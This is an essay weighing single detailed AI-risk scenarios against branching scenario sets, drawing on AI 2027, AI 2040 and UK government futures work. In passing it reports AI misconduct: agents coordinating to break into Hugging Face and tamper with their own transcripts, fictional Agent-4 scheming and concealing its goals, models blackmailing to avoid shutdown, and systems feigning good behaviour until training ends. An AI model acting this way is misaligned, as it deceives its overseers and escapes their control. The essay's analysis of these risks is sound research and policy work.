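# Should AI risk scenarios commit to one storyline or branch on the disputed questions?

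## What it means for an AI scenario to commit or to branch

A scenario describes how the future could unfold, sometimes with a probability attached but often without one. Research groups, companies and governments, including the UK's, write scenarios about advanced AI because they have no earlier case to learn from. No society has yet had machines that outdo people at most intellectual work.

Anyone who writes an AI scenario soon runs into questions on which informed people disagree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call these questions cruxes in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They use the word for empirical questions that lead to different estimates of when AI will match humans. Scenario writers need a slightly wider definition, in which a crux is a disputed question whose answer would change what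 people expect or what they should do. An author who commits picks one answer to each crux and follows the resulting path in detail, producing a single storyline. The alternative is to branch by publishing a scenario set, which is several scenarios that give different answers to one or more cruxes.

### Scenario, forecast and plan

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a futures studies guide, sorts texts about the future by what their users want to know. A forecast predicts what will happen, preferably with a probability. A plan sets out how to reach a target. A scenario in the strict sense explores what can happen, and Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, early developers of the method, would not have called a forecast a scenario. The guide also counts predictions as scenarios because so many practitioners do.

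The problem is that one text can serve all three purposes. Suppose someone writes that in March 2029 a company called Halden hands nearly all of its AI research to its own AI system, and that in September the government halts the work for six months after inspectors catch the system concealing its mistakes. Read as a forecast, the passage needs a probability, and by October 2029 anyone can check it. Read as an exploration, it raises practical questions that are worth asking even if the events have only a 5% chance of happening, such as whether the inspectors would have a legal right to enter the building and who would sign the order. Read as a plan, it describes what the author wants the government to do, and a critic who replies that no government will do it has not yet shown that the plan is a bad one.

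The wording doesn't settle which reading is right, so the author has to state it. One forecasting group has published both kinds. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from the same team a year later, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) from 2030 to 2040.

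### The first crux: takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, but people measure it differently. As Sarma and colleagues explain, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses clock time, so "fast" means minutes to days and "slow" means decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. People can therefore agree on the events and still disagree about whether to call the takeoff fast or slow.

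The case for a fast takeoff rests on a feedback loop, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI systems that can do research build better AI systems, which can then do more and better research. But each new advance tends to be harder to find than the last. The returns to research effort, written *r*, measure the balance between these two effects. Progress slows when *r* is below 1, keeps its pace at 1, and accelerates above 1. Estimates of *r* from past AI progress in three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

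It is a large assumption that nothing else gets in the way. People who expect a gradual takeoff think AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, and only then dramatically, with effects that everyone can see at each stage. Others expect bottlenecks to persist, so superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after research is fully automated. Experiments need computing power, some tasks may resist automation, and a single training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone probably cannot produce the explosion, but the data needed to tell whether they must are missing.

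Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds a further obstacle in the mathematics. A common model makes the rate of improvement depend on the current capability *A*:

dA/dt = kA^p

This gives exponential growth when *p* equals 1, and a curve that climbs towards a vertical line at a finite date when *p* is above 1. Ord shows that the second is possible only if the generation time, the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation still takes a week, capability may outgrow any exponential, but it never reaches the vertical line. This makes the most extreme models less plausible but offers policymakers little comfort, since a tenfold speed-up is possible without that kind of growth, and Ord thinks that AI-accelerated AI research might be "extremely dangerous".

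The answer matters for policy mainly because of timing. In a gradual takeoff, governments can watch the indicators and build capacity as they go. In a fast one, most of the gains may come inside a company before outsiders see any product, and laws drafted in response will come too late. Chan and colleagues therefore want reporting duties and emergency plans in place beforehand. They judge that the productivity gains from automation are still below the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Anthropic, a leading AI company, reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

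### The second crux: alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make very capable AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, made the hopeful case in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. During 2025, Anthropic's models came to behave much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to lure another into misconduct and a third grades the result. Fairly simple additions to the training data essentially eliminated one class of misconduct, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Leike concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, but he thinks people don't have to do it directly. In his view, they need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research, check its work while they can still follow it, and let it tackle the harder problem.

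His colleague Evan Hubinger also thinks well of current models but is much less reassured by that. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, argues that people can still read what today's models do and judge whether it was wrong, and that the hard part begins when they can't. Hubinger worries most about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Resources and influence help with nearly all such tasks, and a system that had acquired its own goals would have a reason to behave well until training ended. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20–25%, and he thinks developers have barely begun such training. He sees little evidence to rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme, which falls between the steam engine and P versus NP, the best-known problem in theoretical computer science, on the scale of difficulty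 he uses.

So the two men disagree less about present models than about how much people can infer from good behaviour in systems they can check about systems they can't. Estimates of the danger vary accordingly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

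Later events have weakened the hopeful side's case. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents assigned to separate cybersecurity tests coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Because investigators could still work out what had happened, the incident is evidence against the idea that developers had nearly finished the easy part, but it leaves Hubinger's question about the hard part open.

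If alignment is easy, a slowdown delays medical and other benefits while adding little safety, and the more pressing problem may be who controls the systems. If alignment is hard, researchers need more time, and limits on how fast capabilities grow start to look worthwhile despite their drawbacks. Some actions, which planners call robust options, do acceptably well in every branch considered. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, cites Anthropic's planning for optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. Better safety tests are useful in all three because they can confirm that a safe system is safe or convince outsiders that an unsafe one is not.

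### Four designs for one story

Halden's story can take four forms. In the single storyline, the company hands over its research in March 2029, and by September the work runs ten times faster than before. The newest system conceals its real goals. Inspectors notice oddities, but the managers continue, and by the end of 2030 nobody can switch the system off. The author has answered both cruxes by making takeoff fast and alignment hard.

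She could instead add a fork on a decision, a branch point where the futures differ in what someone chooses. Everything stays the same until September. Then the government either lets Halden carry on, with the ending just described, or halts the work for six months while the researchers go back to an older version, retrain it and regain control. She still has not branched on either crux, though the two endings make the text look open-minded. In both, research speeds up tenfold and the system conceals its goals. A reader who expects a shortage of computing power to hold research to twice its old speed will not find that future in either ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues likewise wrote their second, more hopeful ending "starting from roughly the same premises" as the first. To tell whether an author has committed, readers need to check which disputed facts differ between the endings, rather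 than count the endings.

A fork on a fact is a branch point where the futures differ in how the world turns out to be. Halden hands over its research as before, and the split doesn't depend on anyone's choice. On one branch, experiments queue for computing time and research only doubles in speed, while on the other it speeds up tenfold. This lets the author attach conditional forecasts, which are probabilities for one event given that another has happened. For example, she might give a 60% chance that Halden loses control of its system if research speeds up tenfold, and 15% if it only doubles. She can also name a signpost, an observable event that shows which branch the world is on, such as the gap between Halden's successive models falling below one month.

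Whether a fork concerns a fact or a decision depends partly on the reader. Convergence Analysis observes that a condition that is fixed for one actor may be one that another can change. The minister who signs the order to halt is making a decision, while a rival company has to treat the order as a fact.

The last design is a set of parallel futures with no shared opening. The author builds a grid whose axes are critical uncertainties, meaning factors she judges both important and uncertain. With the two cruxes as axes, Halden appears in four separate stories.

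| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Halden has a reliable system far ahead of its rivals', and politicians fight over who commands it | Halden loses control of its system within two years |
| Slow takeoff | Several companies draw level during the 2030s, and jobs dominate the politics of AI | A series of small failures gives inspectors time to learn and tighten the rules |

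Each cell is a single storyline, so the branching is only visible across the whole set. Some reports also combine designs. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five core scenarios, based on whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate. Each scenario then splits into two paths, for ten endings in total.

Considering cruxes together can change a conclusion. Convergence Analysis points out that someone who generally prefers advanced AI to come later may want it sooner if alignment proves easy. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Two cruxes with three answers each give nine futures, and a study by Kilian and colleagues, which Convergence Analysis describes, had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. The researchers used morphological analysis, which involves listing every combination of factor values and removing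 the inconsistent ones. With the help of an expert survey, they narrowed the combinations to four scenarios.

### The most likely path and the middle of the range

An author who commits still has to choose which story to tell. The most likely one is a natural choice, but readers can easily mistake it for the middle of what she expects. Suppose Halden's author gives these chances for the year in which some company first automates its AI research:

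| Year | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 20% | 30% |
| 2030 | 15% | 45% |
| 2031 | 12% | 57% |
| 2032 | 10% | 67% |
| 2033–2037 | 18% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes one half, is 2031, later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. A story set in 2029 uses the modal year, though its author thinks it 70% likely that the event comes later or never. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their scenario to clear up confusion between the mode and the median, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

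A whole path is even less likely. Suppose the author also gives fast takeoff a 60% chance and hard alignment a 60% chance, each independent of the other and of the year. The path with 2029, fast takeoff and hard alignment then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 7%. No other path in the same detail is more likely, yet this one still has a 93% chance of not happening. She also cannot choose a median path, because whole stories, unlike dates, have no order from low to high. She can move the story to the median year, 2031, so that it is roughly as likely to be too early as too late, but its probability then drops to about 4%.

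### What the choice turns on

The choice between committing and branching depends on four questions, and a design that does well on one may do badly on another. The first is whether a single vivid story persuades more people to take a possibility seriously or loses everyone who rejects its premises. The second is how each design affects anchoring, the habit of judging too close to a figure or story that someone has supplied. A reader of Halden's story may fix on 2029 despite the author's own odds, and it is uncertain whether a second branch would weaken that effect. The third is which design is more useful for decisions. A minister who must decide today whether to draft a halt order might learn more from one detailed rehearsal, or from a comparison of four futures. The fourth is whether the scenario can be checked against events. By the start of 2031 everyone will know whether Halden's single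 storyline came true, whereas a set of branches wide enough to hold every outcome can hardly turn out wrong unless its author has attached probabilities or signposts to them.

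## The case for one detailed storyline

The AI Futures Project, the American nonprofit behind *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, has made the fullest case for telling one story in detail. Its members think that working through a future step by step exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in general arguments, so a scenario is useful to its writers even before they finish it.

### From *What 2026 Looks Like* to *AI 2027*

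Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the group, made a first attempt in August 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the *Footnotes* to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland credit it with predicting the rise of chatbots, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping export controls on AI chips. Kokotajlo also foresaw chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the use of more computing power on each answer. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the piece got many things wrong but call it "surprisingly successful" overall. The record is encouraging, although they chose which successes to list, and none of those successes settles how fast AI will improve itself or how hard it is to align.

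*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was a much larger effort by five authors. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays a company or government and pursues its interests. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

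Kokotajlo told Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, that at each point the team wrote what it thought was most likely to happen next. This method is sensible, but it can miss the most likely overall path. Suppose, in the Halden example again, that the government has a 60% chance of leaving Halden alone and a 40% chance of halting the work. If it does nothing, three outcomes are equally likely, so each has a 20% chance overall. If it orders a halt, one outcome has a 90% chance of following, which gives that path a 36% chance overall. An author who always chooses the likelier step will write one of the 20% stories instead of the 36% one. Starting again from the beginning helps, because by then the author knows where each early choice leads.

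### What *AI 2027* holds fixed

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, as it builds increasingly capable AI systems. OpenBrain automates its AI research during 2027, and its fourth system, Agent-4, makes that research 50 times faster. Superintelligence arrives within months, so the scenario commits to a fast takeoff.

They also commit to one answer on alignment. In the footnotes, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe Agent-4's goals as a jumble of drives that training happened to reward, such as doing research, impressing automated graders and strengthening its own collective of copies. Agent-4 follows OpenBrain's written principles only as a means to those ends. The company's staff find signs of this, and its leaders must decide whether to keep using the system while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

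In the "race" ending, the developer keeps using Agent-4, which designs its successor to make the world safe for Agent-4, and humanity doesn't survive. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers go back to an earlier model and build a new one from it, without the internal memory that had made its predecessor's reasoning unreadable. People keep control of AI, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

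The story forks on a decision, and both endings share the fast takeoff and the misaligned Agent-4. The second ending also assumes that alignment is hard but can be solved with a few more months of careful work. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that this ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. Readers who think alignment will take decades, or who expect Agent-4 to turn out harmless, will find neither ending believable.

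AI 2027 expresses more doubt in its footnotes than in its plot. It says there that it is quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about people's well-being to some extent, and very plausible that nobody would catch it scheming. An author who wanted to branch on facts could have split the story at either point.

### Asking what happens next

The AI Futures Project explains why it works this way in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Scenario scrutiny means trying to write a plausible, concrete story in which a policy proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives. If the writer can't produce such a story, the proposal probably has a weakness.

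Some proposals turn out to have little content. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AI may have no idea who would own the computers or who would vote. Other proposals don't cover what happens after their goal is met. Many American strategists want to reach human-level AI before China does, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what they would do after that. If China responds with a crash programme and catches up in a year, the goal of winning the race doesn't specify whether the winner should use that year to sabotage the programme, negotiate, or simply enjoy faster economic growth.

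Retraining schemes rely on displaced workers moving into new kinds of jobs, as they did in earlier waves of automation. If AI takes over all office work, those workers might move into manual jobs, but automated researchers can then work on robotics, which could replace them there too. In a detailed storyline, the writer has to say how long the manual jobs will last, and the comparison with past automation starts to look weak.

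The group's most detailed example concerns liability law. If Congress passed a law in 2026 making AI developers pay for any harm their systems cause, whether or not they were careless, it might well keep some risky products from reaching the public. Later in the story, OpenBrain has Agent-4, doesn't know whether it is aligned, and has a rival, DeepCent, two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it carries on, but shutting the system down means giving up the lead. A lawsuit can deter the managers only if courts will still be able to act after the disaster, and the law does nothing about DeepCent. The AI Futures Project concludes that liability does not address the central problem of this story.

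That conclusion depends on how the story answers the disputed questions. If instead takeoff is slow and the main danger comes from criminals using commercial products, victims can sue, insurers raise premiums, and companies become more careful before anything irreversible happens. The AI Futures Project accepts this, but objects when people who expect a race and misaligned AI still recommend liability.

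This example is also stricter than the group's general standard. Under that standard, a policy's supporters should be able to write at least one plausible scenario in which it solves the hard problems, set in a world of their choosing. Liability can meet that standard, although meeting it isn't enough to justify a policy. The example tests the policy in a world that someone else has chosen, so a failure there should trouble only people who find that world likely.

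For policies meant as one part of a larger package, the group suggests a fairer test, in which the writer adds the policy to the default story and checks whether the ending changes. If it doesn't, the writer looks for a story in which the policy would matter and asks how likely that story is. In effect, the test becomes a small exercise in branching.

### Keeping the parts consistent

A detailed storyline also has to be internally consistent. *AI 2027* calculates that OpenBrain could run about 200,000 copies of Agent-3, the system before Agent-4, at 30 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. It assumes that each superhuman programmer requires about four copies, which gives 50,000 programmers. Having included that number, the writers also had to estimate how much faster research would go, and they settled on algorithms improving four times as fast. That makes overall progress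 about twice as fast, because only about half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and the rest came from more computing power. A writer who predicts only that AI will "accelerate research" does not have to reconcile these figures.

Writing one detailed storyline can also lead its writers to change a policy. While drafting *AI 2040*, the team wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. Neither government would trust the other to keep such a promise, so each would need a way to check what was happening in the other's data centres. Much of the technology for doing that didn't exist, so the team added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They named the programme after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. They say this also changed their real policy priorities.

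The order of events matters because time is short. In *AI 2040*, the deal comes in 2029, and without it companies would fully automate AI research in 2030. Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on both scenarios, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Governments that began work only after signing would have it in 2030 or 2031, possibly too late. The published plan deals with part of the delay by starting with a complete pause in training, which inspectors can check with cruder methods.

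This is probably the best evidence that the method works, since the authors found and fixed a fault in their own plan. But they found it because they had put dated events in order. An author who wrote four branches in the same detail would also have noticed the missing technology, at least in every branch with a deal. The benefit comes from detail, and a single storyline is the easiest way to get it.

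### *AI 2040* and its alternative plans

In July 2026 the group published the results as *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan is a recommendation, but the AI Futures Project is also predicting what would happen if governments adopted it.

In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the winner proposes a deal to China. The two countries track down the world's AI chips, pause training and send inspectors to each other's data centres. Research then resumes in the open. As Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look* (2026), companies would share "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. If the deal breaks down, either country can destroy the data centres built under it. AI matches top human experts by 2035, when the signatories pause again to work on alignment. In 2040 they carefully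 resume development towards superintelligence.

*AI 2040* compares this plan with four other choices the US could make in 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates from a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors. The table's third column shows how long it takes to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that could seize control of the world. The last column shows the range of odds five of the authors give each plan of happening.

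| Plan | What the US does | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C | Lets the leading company use some of its lead for safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
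| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks a worldwide halt for at least several years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Hamamoto also mentions a version of Plan C with domestic regulation, which does slightly better than the version in the table.

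All five plans start from the same world, in which nobody has solved alignment, the US and China distrust each other, and a full-speed race would lead from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. For the endings of Plans C and D, the authors refer readers to the slowdown and race endings of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that they want different scenarios to have different default years because they are unsure about the timing, so they used 2027 first and then 2030. Their two big scenarios vary the date and the government's choices but keep takeoff fast and alignment hard.

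The writers also hold America's good judgement fixed. Alexander says the US is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably and will cheat when it benefits them. The writers therefore had to give China reasons to sign. In the story, China fears social disruption and loss of control, and a country losing a race gains from an enforced tie. The writers didn't have to justify America's choice in the same way. The story can show what would follow if a president adopted Plan A, but it offers little evidence that one would, and the writers' own odds reflect that.

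The authors differ in how strongly they believe the fixed answers. According to Hamamoto, their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10%, for Kokotajlo, to 55%, for Ryan Greenblatt. Under Plan A they all fall between 70% and 81%. Choosing Plan A over Plan D therefore improves the chance by at least 60 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view and by at most 26 in Greenblatt's. Both men can endorse the plan, but a government weighing its drawbacks would want to know whose estimate is more accurate, which it can't learn from the story.

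The choice between Plan A and Plan S, a complete halt, raises the same difficulty. The authors are sympathetic to a halt and think it might even be better, but they prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade. They say the choice depends on how long a deal with China would last and how hard alignment is. The five plans branch on a decision rather than on these questions of fact.

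### Making critics name the step they reject

A concrete story gives opponents something definite to attack. Kokotajlo and colleagues invited readers to argue with *AI 2027* and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They also argue that specific predictions let people check years later who was right.

The reactions to *AI 2040* partly support this. Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. One reader, Kyle Corbitt, found the technology roughly plausible but couldn't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, which the plan proposes so that the US could easily seize them in a crisis. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to the story's 50% economic growth in 2032, as Hamamoto reports. Each rejected a particular step, and the authors could defend it, change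 it or show that the plan works without it.

The writer Andy Masley listed the story's premises, including very rapid progress, difficult alignment and AI that can readily replace human labour. He has no firm opinion on any of them, but once he granted them, he was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions. Separating the quality of the reasoning from the truth of the premises in this way helps people locate where they disagree.

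Criticism has also changed the authors' minds. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought the scenario placed too much weight on the race with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he now regrets letting nothing important happen in the story before the international deal. He could identify the exact part he would change because the scenario set out a specific sequence of events. He thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make an agreement with China more likely. In August the group published tentative proposals for such regulation.

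But some critics reject a story's premise rather than a single step in it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole of *AI 2040* so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. He doubts that superintelligence would bring anything close to unlimited power, and if he is right, most of the plot wouldn't happen. More detail can't settle that argument, because all the later events depend on the premise he rejects. A detailed story works best for people who already share its answers to the main disputed questions and disagree about what follows.

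### The costs the authors concede

The AI Futures Project concedes that a scenario doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of or which details the argument depends on. Readers don't want to be told in the middle of a story that the US nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so the group puts the uncertainty in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements.

Footnotes and commentary can identify which details of a storyline are incidental. One footnote to *AI 2027* says that it specifies a particular kind of government contract only to be concrete. But readers missed the footnote on 2027 as the modal year, and the team moved it to the foreword. The 2040 scenario has a similar problem. Alexander says that superintelligence follows soon after the handover of power to AI in 2040 only "for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems ask for time until 2100, people should give it to them. *Plan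 A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, adds that the scenario's writers seem careful to avoid calling the handover wise.

Ngo thinks the mixture of hope and forecast makes it hard to tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Mowshowitz reports that many readers struggled with this, and replies that a story has to choose one path. He thinks the alternative is no scenarios at all, which would be far worse, but he does not mention the option of telling several.

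Length is a simpler problem. The group recommends giving busy officials a short list of main ideas alongside the story. *AI 2040* is 90 pages long and gained a one-page summary for policymakers in September, two months after publication.

False confidence is harder to deal with. Authors may trust a future more after writing it down in detail, while remaining confused about the parts they skipped, and psychologists have found that people overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily imagine. The group replies that writing a scenario still removes more confusion than arguing in the abstract, and that outside reviewers can find the confusion that remains. It offers examples for the first claim but no measurements. The second claim is reasonable but limited. Reviewers and tabletop players are good at spotting a government that ignores its own interests, but an exercise that begins with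 a misaligned Agent-4 can't test whether Agent-4 would have been misaligned.

Kokotajlo's favourite precedent is a war game that Japanese commanders held before the Battle of Midway in 1942 to test their plan. He told Lawfare that the officer playing the Americans placed his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they did much the same thing. Kokotajlo tells the story to show how seriously armed forces test their plans, but it also shows planners keeping a single storyline after seeing a second branch that depended on a disputed fact.

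The last drawback is that a single storyline has to represent all the other possible paths. The AI Futures Project calls this perhaps the biggest risk, since even a best guess may be unlikely. It says that policies should also work in many other plausible worlds, and that it intends to write scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points. So far, its two large scenarios haven't included a slow takeoff or easy alignment. The second took most of the team's time for a year, and in announcing its release, the project said that it may start another but that "these megaprojects take so much time".

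## The case for branching on the disputed questions

The basic argument for a set of scenarios is that when nobody can settle a disputed question, planners should test their plans under each serious answer. For example, a liability law that fails against Agent-4 could still work well if takeoff is slow. A government that doesn't know which to expect would want to see both results before it legislates.

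The method became prominent at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), Shell's planners wrote several futures, ranging from one in which producers restricted the oil supply to one with no crisis. When the embargo came in 1973, the company's leaders had already thought through a disruption. Planners have since agreed that each future in a good set must be possible, though not necessarily likely, and that the futures must differ in structure rather than vary a single base case. The two endings of *AI 2027* probably don't meet the second requirement, because they share premises.

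### Experts who have not converged

Corin Katzke applies this reasoning to AI in an essay for Convergence Analysis. He starts with the poor record of AI prediction. In a large survey, AI researchers disagreed so much on many questions that many of them must have been wrong, and their answers changed with the wording. Professional forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, but advanced AI has no precedent. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of different AI questions, found that Metaculus predictions did somewhat better.

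The Forecasting Research Institute brought together subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), asked them to estimate the risks of human extinction, and gave them incentives to persuade each other. After months of debate and thousands of forecasts, the experts still put the risk from AI much higher, and neither group had persuaded the other. An author who writes a single storyline has to take a side in disputes like this.

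This evidence is a few years old, and the tournament was about extinction rather than takeoff speed or alignment difficulty. But experts haven't become much more confident since. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), found that the experts consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress.

Disagreement shows that committing to one storyline is risky, though it doesn't make every answer equally credible or determine how many branches to write. Sarma and colleagues report a related complaint from sceptics of detailed stories, that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Branching doesn't remove that problem, since each path is also a series of steps, but it at least lets readers see that other paths exist.

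### Anthropic's three levels of difficulty

*Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases that Anthropic planned for. This very simple set branches only on alignment difficulty and has no stories. The company wanted to develop better techniques for making AI safe, alongside safety tests, which are useful in all three cases.

In the passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, the effect of those techniques depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, they help developers train beneficial systems. In the intermediate case, they may be what prevents a catastrophe. In the pessimistic case, they fail, and Anthropic would treat that failure as a key sign that the problem is insoluble.

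So how well the techniques work is evidence about which of the three cases holds, but it is hard to interpret. A technique can fail because researchers haven't found the right version yet, and it can seem to work because the system has learned to hide its goals.

Anthropic's staff still disagree about which case they are in. Leike is close to the optimistic end, and Hubinger is much less optimistic. When they wrote, the company still could not drop any of its branches after nearly three years of research.

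### From three futures to fifteen million

A set of scenarios that branches on one disputed question is easy to handle. The economist Anton Korinek considered three possibilities for human-level AI: arrival in about five years, arrival in about 20 years, and business as usual. Combining those with Anthropic's three levels gives nine futures, which a planner can still go through one at a time.

The number of combinations grows quickly as more questions are added. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well EU competition law would work as AI develops. They used five variables, four with three possible values and one with six, which gives 486 combinations. They mostly examined the variables one at a time, which kept the work manageable but hid any effect that appears only when two variables change together. The study by Kilian and colleagues, with 47 values spread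 over its factors, had 15,116,544 combinations.

Morphological analysis makes such numbers manageable because people can judge pairs of values instead of fifteen million whole futures. Forty-seven values form at most 47 × 46 ÷ 2 = 1,081 pairs, which a panel of experts can get through. If two values can't occur together, the planner strikes out that pair, which also eliminates every combination containing it.

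Besides looking for contradictions, however, Kilian and colleagues relied on experts' forecasts of each factor. Their four scenarios capture clusters in those forecasts, and Katzke points out that the scenarios are therefore only as predictive as the forecasts. This is awkward for Katzke, who recommends scenario sets because such forecasts are unreliable. Pruning the scenarios this way still depends on the experts' guesses, but readers are less likely to notice them at that stage.

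Other researchers have tried to avoid listing combinations. Clarke and colleagues drew a diagram of how 26 factors affect one another and the chance of an existential catastrophe, so that a planner can change one factor and follow the consequences. Katzke considers this approach fragile because it depends on getting a great many relationships right at the start.

Abdelwahed and colleagues use software to search for possible outcomes. One of their tests involves six countries, which form 15 pairs. Each pair can be at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. The user specifies which events can happen and what each country wants, and the program finds every outcome reachable within five events. Starting from January 2021, it produced eight narratives. Five pairs of countries went to war in at least one narrative, including all three pairs that had actually gone to war by January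 2026.

That is a good result, but the researchers published it after those wars had happened, and hindsight may have influenced which events they allowed. Someone also still has to judge what is possible, and an event that nobody enters into the software will not appear in any future.

### How the UK government chose five futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is an example of morphological analysis. The office, which advises British ministers, consulted more than 70 experts and grouped 27 initial uncertainties into five: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

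Next, it gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Staff compared every extreme with every other and struck out the pairs that seemed implausible or incoherent. Each struck pair ruled out eight of the 32 combinations. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted to help identify the five most diverse and interesting, and the writers restored the intermediate values they had left out to keep the sorting simple.

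The office also deliberately left out all largely benign futures. It wanted officials to test new policies against the scenarios, so it assumed that the British government would introduce no new ones, and most of the experts thought that AI would need government intervention to go well. That makes sense for a stress test, but a reader who took the five scenarios as a fair sample of what might happen would be too pessimistic.

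The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, revises the set. It separates job losses from the spread of AI, which makes six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. Six five-point scales allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which the office describes these five:

| Scenario | Capability | Access to models | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
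| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

"Security" here covers both whether AI does what its operators intend and whether criminals can misuse it. The office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

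### How 512 combinations became ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 factors. It kept nine that mattered to policymakers and were as independent of one another as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether anyone knows how to align systems too capable for people to judge their work. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

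The Centre then describes four exclusions:

- It dropped worlds in which alignment is unsolved but AI research isn't automated, because misalignment would be less dangerous there.
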